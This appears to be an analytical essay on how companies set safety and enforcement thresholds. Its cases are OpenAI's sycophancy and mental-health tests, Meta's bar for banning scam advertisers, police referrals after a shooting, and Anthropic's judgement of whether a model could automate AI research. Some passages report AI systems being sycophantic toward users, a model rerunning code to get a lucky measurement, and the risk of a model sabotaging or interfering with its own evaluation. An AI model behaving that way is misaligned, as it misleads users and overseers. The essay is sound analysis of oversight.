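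OpenAI defined the categories itself, in guides it calls taxonomies. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 clinicians from a network OpenAI had built supported the work. OpenAI says they wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' answers, and gave general guidance. It does not list checking the prevalence count among their tasks, and outsiders could not repeat the count without access to the conversations.

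The true numbers could be higher or lower. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people with apparent signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI published no error rate with the estimate. The system could also miss people, because some people in distress never say anything it would recognise. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers everyone who may be vulnerable, a much larger group than those who show signs in a particular week.

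OpenAI reported only relative improvements in how often ChatGPT responded badly, such as a 65% fall in the rate of replies that did not fully comply with its mental health taxonomy. Without the rate before or after, readers cannot work out how many people still received a poor reply.

The size of the improvement also depended on who did the grading. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found that compliant answers rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the new one, so failures fell by almost 90%. Clinicians who rated a different set of answers found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The two results do not contradict each other, because they use different older models for comparison, but the automated result gives a much more favorable impression.

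When OpenAI began reporting emotional reliance and mental health as part of its regular tests, the software developer Simon Willison complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained beyond category names. OpenAI counts a response as a pass if it contains nothing that the company's own policies disallow, so OpenAI can change the score by changing either the model or the policy.

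### Whether the new tests can stop a launch

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. The promise addressed the mistake OpenAI had made with HH.

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing how it tested the model. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the 0.052 and 0.145 scores came from the same scoring method, they partly show how well the model learned to get good scores from that method. The drop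 among real users is more reassuring, though it also depends on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy.

The card had no score for emotional dependence, which OpenAI was still working out how to measure. In October 2025, OpenAI announced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and by November it had added them to its pre-launch review. Later versions of these tests check every reply instead of only the last, and use simulated users to keep a difficult conversation going.

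The August 2026 launch of ChatGPT's new default models shows how important these tests are. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares the models with the June version. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7%, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled to 9.9%. OpenAI described the change as statistically significant. The score for emotional reliance fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, which OpenAI considered broadly comparable.

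OpenAI launched the models anyway. It said that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. This was a better argument than the one for HH, because the experiments measured harmful replies as well as what users liked. The simulated conversations are also deliberately extreme, and the new model still did better on self-harm than the version from May.

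OpenAI did not disclose the size of the experiments, and small ones can easily miss a rare harm. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, an experiment with 100,000 users would include about 150 of them. Only some of those would receive a bad reply, so a large increase in bad replies could go unnoticed.

The August card has sections on hallucinations, jailbreaks and mental health but none on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before broader use inside the company, but it set out no score on the other three tests that would have prevented the launch. The emotional reliance tests inform OpenAI's launch decisions, but outsiders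 cannot check those decisions against a published limit.

### A gap in knowledge or a conflict of interest

OpenAI presents the episode mainly as a gap in knowledge. Its tests were not broad enough, and it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT. A good deal of evidence supports this account. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT, and flattery is harder to measure than logins. It withdrew HH within days, although public ridicule gave it a commercial reason to do so. GPT-5 is stronger evidence of good faith, because OpenAI made it less validating even though some users then complained that it was cold. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o at that point but kept it available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it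 was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired.

The danger was already known, however. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

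A gap in knowledge explains why OpenAI had no sycophancy score in April 2025, but not why it launched the update when its own specialists were uneasy. OpenAI could have delayed the launch while it investigated, but it gave more weight to evidence that users liked HH than to a warning about the way HH was pleasing them. The people judging that evidence worked for a company that needed ChatGPT to grow, which is a conflict of interest even if they were all sincere. That conflict may also help explain the gap in knowledge. Return rates had support in the product team from 2023, while a sycophancy test was still unfinished when HH came out.

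In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies (Digital Policy Alert, *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*), asking them to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" (quoted in California Insider). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight states filed in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other cases, many of which a California court is handling together. If the Slack messages from April 2025 are disclosed in these cases, they could settle whether the Model Behavior team had identified the problem before the launch.

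## Setting the level at which a detector acts

A company that has built a detector for a harm still has to decide when to act on its results. The detector gives each case a score, and somebody picks the threshold at which the company bans an advertiser, closes an account or calls the police. With a higher threshold, the company acts against fewer innocent people but misses more guilty ones, so whoever sets it is choosing how to divide the harm from the detector's mistakes between the wrongly accused and the victims of the people it misses.

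### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. Let C_false be the cost of acting against someone harmless (a false positive) and C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful case alone (a false negative). If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

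p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold should be 50%. If a missed fraud costs four times as much as a wrongful ban, it should be 20%. A company that bans advertisers only above 95% is acting as if a wrongful ban cost 19 times as much as a missed fraud, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95, even if nobody there wrote that number down.

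This reading holds under two conditions. The score must be a true probability, so that about 95 of every 100 advertisers who score 95% are fraudulent. The company must also have only two options, to ban or to do nothing. If it has a milder measure for doubtful cases, it can reasonably keep a higher bar for bans.

A hypothetical advertising platform suspects 5,000 advertisers of fraud. Its detector scores 1,000 of them above 95%, of whom 970 are fraudulent and 30 are honest. The other 4,000 score between 50% and 95%, of whom 2,800 are fraudulent and 1,200 are honest. Each fraudulent advertiser takes $3,000 from its victims, and a wrongful ban costs an honest business $3,000 in lost sales.

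| | 95% bar | 50% bar |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers banned | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 970 | 3,770 |
| Frauds missed | 2,800 | 0 |
| Honest businesses banned | 30 | 1,230 |
| Share of bans that are correct | 97% | 75% |
| Total cost of errors | $8.5 million | $3.7 million |
| Total cost if a wrongful ban costs 19 times as much ($57,000) | $10.1 million | $70.1 million |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 50% stops 2,800 more frauds and bans 1,200 more honest businesses, or about 2.3 frauds stopped for each honest business banned. The lower threshold is therefore better unless a wrongful ban does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a missed fraud. But the higher threshold makes the platform look better, because it could truthfully announce that 97% of its bans were correct while three quarters of the frauds among its suspects continued.

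### Whose costs count

The $3,000 losses fall on victims and honest businesses, so the platform's own losses are different. Suppose every advertiser pays the platform $1,000, which it loses if it bans them, whether they are honest or not. Suppose also that a fraudulent advertiser who stays costs the platform $1,050 in fines, complaints and departing users. A ban then makes financial sense for the platform only when p × $1,050 is more than $1,000, which puts the threshold for a ban at about 95%.

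The detector and the advertisers haven't changed, but the threshold has risen from 50% to 95% because the rule now uses the platform's costs. If the platform expected a fraudulent advertiser to cost it less than $1,000, no score would be high enough to make a ban financially worthwhile for it. Nobody has to do this calculation deliberately, since it is enough that the product team's figures include lost fees but not victims' losses.

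### Meta's bar for scam advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has faced this choice on a large scale. In late 2025 the Reuters journalists Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham reported on internal Meta documents, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes honoured. In December 2024 Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These advertisements earned it about $7 billion a year.

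Meta's automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those rated at least 95% likely. Likely scammers below that threshold could still advertise, but "penalty bids" made them pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta sold fewer scam advertisements as a result but earned more from each one, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

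Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, Meta did not make money overall by charging suspected fraudsters more. The penalty may also lower the 19-to-1 ratio. If penalty bids prevented half the harm, a ban could prevent only the other half, and a 95% threshold would imply a ratio of 9.5 to 1. That is still a heavy weighting against bans, and the surcharge went to Meta rather than to the people deceived by the remaining advertisements.

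Meta also set different thresholds for different advertisers. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Size alone is a poor reason for leniency, because although a large advertiser loses more from a wrongful ban, a large fraudster also reaches more victims. A lower threshold would not have caught every scam. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules.

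Meta's staff also compared revenue with fines, as the invented platform might, and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, six months' revenue from the legally riskier scam advertisements was $3.5 billion, more than "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". If Meta had considered only that comparison, it would have banned nobody, so it clearly weighed other things too. Stone said that users and legitimate advertisers don't want scams, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

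### Revenue limits on enforcement

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it could have removed less than 4% of the $3.5 billion before reaching that limit.

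The manager in charge noted that the allowance covered revenue from scam advertisements as well as from harmless ones that Meta blocked by mistake. Correct bans therefore counted against the allowance just as wrongful ones did, although only wrongful bans are errors under the cost rule. This is the clearest case in the documents of a commercial interest influencing a safety threshold.

Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He has some support from another Meta plan. Meta estimated that advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods had brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, and managers wanted to lower that share to 7.3% within a year. That would be hard to do within a 0.15% limit unless legitimate advertisers bought the freed ad space. Stone also called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive", but gave no corrected figure.

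Meta for a time enforced its rules more strictly against Chinese advertisers. It sold more than $18 billion of advertising to Chinese companies in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of it was for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

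In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. Agencies that were official Meta partners controlled the accounts behind more than three quarters of the spending. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object.

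Human reviewers had already found that the great majority of the advertisements those accounts ran were banned, so doubt about guilt, the usual reason for a high threshold, hardly applied. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### What regulators and users could see

Meta's Ad Library is a searchable public database of its advertisements. In 2024 Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using it as a simple test of how well the company fought scams. According to a Reuters article carried by Carrier Management, the staff then worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff soon reported finding no scams on four days in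 a row, and Meta added the method to a "playbook" for other countries.

Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. Meta did remove the advertisements from both, which protected some users. But a drop in scams in the library searches shows a drop overall only if the searches are a fair sample of all advertisements, and they stopped being one when Meta cleaned up the results it expected regulators to see. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

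Meta's main evidence of progress is a 58% fall in users' reports of scam advertisements over 18 months, which Stone announced in November 2025. The fall may well reflect fewer scams, as the tests of penalty bids also suggest. But people report a scam only when they recognise it and expect a report to help. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users. People whose reports were dismissed may have stopped reporting scams, including scam advertisements.

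### Courts and regulators since the disclosures

Private suits against Meta have had mixed results. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' advertisements on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another suit, over Meta's AI tools and fraudulent investment schemes, failed because federal securities law barred the state claims. In August Meta invoked Section 230, a US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what others post, against a suit over fake investment advertisements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

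Public authorities have sued Meta over its own conduct. Santa Clara County in California sued in May over Meta's treatment of advertisers below the threshold, alleging that the company flags likely scams and then charges a premium to run them, according to the law firm BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026). On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a suit. It alleges that Meta helped create some of the advertisements, which matters because Section 230 protects a platform only for other people's content. The state also wants the court to appoint a monitor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, according to Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance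 for Scam Advertising*.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it says that Meta assessed the risk of scam advertisements inadequately and did too little about it, and it suggests verifying advertisers' identities. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding and can still contest it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays the Associated Press. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, far above the $1 billion that its staff had expected.

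Taiwan offers some evidence that penalties on this scale can change a company's financial calculations. Regulators there told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each scam advertisement it ran from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements, though the ministry had also taken other measures. In Meta's own tests, verification led to an immediate fall of up to 29%. The tests also showed that Meta's systems redirected many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, where the company recovered much of the revenue.

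### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's threshold for referring violent users to the police came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police said an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25. OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

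O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then found no "credible and imminent planning". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard quotes the company's threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". The difference between "and" and "or" may be loose wording, but it matters because a credible plan for an attack next year would meet the second version and not the first.

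The reviewers may have disagreed. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a piece by the law firm Edelson that is sharply critical of OpenAI, relays reports that about a dozen employees looked at the activity, that some wanted to contact the police, and that leadership decided against it.

A high bar for police referrals can be consistent with the cost rule, because the harm of a false positive rises with the number of referrals. A single fixed ratio understates that harm. Under such a ratio, if a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, OpenAI should refer anyone whose probability of attacking exceeds about 0.1%. At that bar, 999 of every 1,000 borderline referrals would concern someone who was never going to attack anyone. Police who receive many such referrals may stop taking them seriously, and users may stop discussing violent thoughts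 with a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. OpenAI made a related point when it said that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now take into account that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the suspect's first account if it found it today. She dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", possibly before the shooting. She did not mention in the letter any review of accounts banned under the older criteria. Without such a review, the looser criteria help only with new cases. The suspect had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the suspect's name.

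The evidence of a conflict of interest is weaker than in Meta's case. OpenAI had already banned the account, so a referral would have cost it no revenue from that user. A reputation for privacy does serve OpenAI commercially, but its users also have an interest in privacy. Outsiders cannot judge whether the chats met the old threshold. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, complains that the company refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The lawsuit rests on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

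In October OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). To tell whether the threshold for referral is now too high or too low, a reader would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many of the people they referred turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

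### When a high bar makes sense

A high bar is reasonable when the action would do an innocent person serious damage that is hard to undo. A small shop that finds all its customers through Facebook might not survive a month's ban. The rarity of the harm is a weaker reason for one, because a well-calibrated score already accounts for it. But scores for very rare events are hard to calibrate because there are few real cases to check them against, which justifies some extra caution before calling the police.

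The case for a high bar is much stronger if the company has another way to handle doubtful cases. The invented platform could keep its 95% bar for bans and ask the 4,000 advertisers below it to prove their identity. At $20 each, the lowest price one vendor quoted Meta, the checks would cost $80,000. If they stopped only 29% of the 2,800 frauds, they would save victims about $2.4 million.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that Meta had turned the vendor down because its process was too slow. Meta (2026) nevertheless announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Google had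 already reported verifying more than 90% of its advertisers, whereas Meta's target is a share of revenue. A few very large companies can supply much of a platform's revenue, so Meta could reach its target with most of its advertisers still unverified.

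## Judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

A developer judging whether a model can do a scientist's job has to combine tests, expert opinion and its own experience, because no tool gives a reliable score for that ability. Fraud detection leaves less to judgement, since a detector scores each advertiser and the company only has to choose a cutoff. The developer also bears the cost of any safeguards or delays that follow from its decision.

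### The threshold for automating AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The worry is that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress so much that methods for assessing and limiting risk fall behind. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this finding more tenuous than for any earlier model and thought it highly probable that models could cross it in the near future.

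Anthropic had built automated tests to show when a model had not crossed the threshold. An entry-level researcher can do the tasks in them, so a model that fails cannot replace one. A pass proves much less, because short, well-defined tasks are only part of the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, using an experimental set-up, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. On a suite of small research projects, the model scored 0.613, just above the mark of 0.6. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month, that mark rested on the judgement of the suite's designer.

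Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It also disclosed that employees working under time pressure had used the model itself to debug the testing software and analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk that the model had interfered, but it warned that tight schedules could lead teams to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

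### The staff survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that did not fit well with a yes, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16, and the Risk Report states, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

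That sentence was inaccurate. Anthropic let METR examine the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations for a review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but published it without redactions. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its executive summary, METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

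### How the design could shift the result

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that survey respondents could not choose any answer below "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". This limit affected all 16 respondents, whereas the miscount concerned only one. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have found that no one believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

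Under the rule for setting detector thresholds, a 50% cut-off is also appropriate only if a needless safeguard is as harmful as a missed danger. If missing the danger is nine times as bad, the company should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%. It can't make that decision from a survey that doesn't distinguish 5% from 45%.

The follow-up could lower the number of yeses but not raise it, because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers pointed towards danger. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe a model has crossed the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group answer wrongly because they misread the question. The survey records 6 yeses, 3 of them mistaken, and 10 noes, 1 of them mistaken. If the company talks only to the 6 and corrects every error it finds, it is left with 3 yeses. Talking to all 16 would have given it the true figure of 4. This happens even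 if the conversations are neutral. METR was concerned that they might not be, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had only the summaries to judge from.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", naming the stricter safety level at issue, and told respondents at the top that it was a main input on ruling that level in or out. In the table with the crucial question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this framing led employees to understate what the model could do, but rated the problem as minor.

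Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people who have used a model less are less able to judge it. The median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100%, which Anthropic twice noted was more modest than in the earlier surveys. The change in respondents may explain some of that difference.

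The sample of 16 was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked its respondents at random and all 16 had said no without any follow-up, there would be a one in twenty chance of that result if 17% of its staff disagreed. METR's own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers had also made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, let alone predict how much a model they have barely used might improve with better tools. A larger sample would not remove that doubt.

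Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yeses would mean a model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that for such a model it would "broadly expect" many yeses across most or all of its research fields. Five yeses out of 16 might not have counted as many, and nobody outside the company can say what number would have.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR judged none of these problems critical, and it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March, in a separate review of the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work. It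 said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Months of uneventful use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to launch. If a model had crossed a threshold, evidence from public use would arrive too late to prevent the harm.

METR also found two gaps in Anthropic's argument that a survey could not have filled. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without justifying that choice. It also assumed that danger requires full automation, although progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction.

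Anthropic had less to gain from finding that its model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold than these flaws might suggest. Crossing it would have required a level of security that the company already applied to the model, and a written case that the model's possible misaligned goals posed an acceptably low risk. Anthropic wrote that case anyway and published it as the *Sabotage Risk Report* on February 10, shortly after the launch. It said it wanted to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. That was a sensible response to a measurement it did not fully trust, and it makes it unlikely that Anthropic deliberately manipulated the survey.

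### What later system cards changed

Two months later Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next and much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. This time Anthropic published the raw answers without following up with anyone, and said it suspected the numbers would fall if it followed up. Together these five were 5 of 18, close to the 5 of 16 who had first answered that way about Opus 4.6.

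The survey also mattered less, because Anthropic's main reason for finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers in daily work. Anthropic attributed this judgement to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The company admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to make clear to others. It did publish examples of the model's failures, including one in which Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. These examples are informative, but Anthropic chose them, and readers cannot tell from them how often the model succeeded.

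Anthropic also added a new measure, which combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. Depending on where it split the timeline, its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. By then its threshold included a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but only if AI systems doing research caused it, and Anthropic believed that the gains had other causes. The condition is reasonable, because more staff or computing power could also speed up progress without any feedback loop. The trend also rested on few models and had wide error bars. Even so, deciding whether the threshold had been crossed still depended on an internal judgement, this time about causes.

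In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The earlier judgement about whether a danger threshold had been crossed could therefore carry over, along with any error in it.

By September there was more outside evidence. The autonomy section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a new test called CoBench, several internal measures of research speed, and external testing, and has no heading for a staff survey. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. METR had relied on such tests when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, but this time Anthropic had them before the launch.

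### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

Anthropic changed the threshold between the two surveys. Under the policy in force when it launched Opus 4.6, the AI R&D-4 threshold concerned one entry-level researcher, and the higher AI R&D-5 threshold concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress. Later in February, the company adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the accompanying Risk Report, it assessed whether models can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". By April, version 3.1 had made the threshold more exact. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

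The new threshold resembles the old AI R&D-5 far more than AI R&D-4. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but nobody more senior, might have crossed the threshold in force in early February but not the one in force in April. Anthropic raised the threshold within weeks of writing that it would soon struggle to show its models were below the old one.

However, Anthropic kept the safeguard attached to the lower threshold. It now makes a written case about misaligned goals whenever it relies heavily on a model with access to sensitive systems and some ability to act on its own. In February it accepted that some of its models already met this description. So the company stopped asking a question it could answer only with a weak survey, and accepted the main obligation that a "yes" would have brought. A model can also reach the new threshold by a second route, acceleration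 without full replacement, which covers the possibility that METR said was missing from the February report.

An earlier change is harder to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had little reason to exclude such insiders unless it couldn't yet stop them, in which case the amendment allowed it to comply on schedule. It had written the original requirement itself, and narrowed it just before having to meet it. In Anthropic's favour, the requirement may have been unrealistic, since few companies can stop a determined employee with privileged access. Anthropic also applied the third level to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

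Minor thresholds also change. In one trial, experts used a model to help them write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each plan. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic had said earlier that an average below 25%, or 4.5 failures, would be an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 10%, or 1.8 failures, after further analysis and talks with experts, because it thought this better reflected how hard it is to turn a plan into laboratory work. The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result. Those who had used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but they had four days instead of three, which may explain why the newer model appeared less dangerous.

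### A threshold that slowed development

Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. Six months later, its competitor OpenAI slowed down under its own framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, states that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

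OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Tests on an unfinished model can therefore interrupt its training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, and that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

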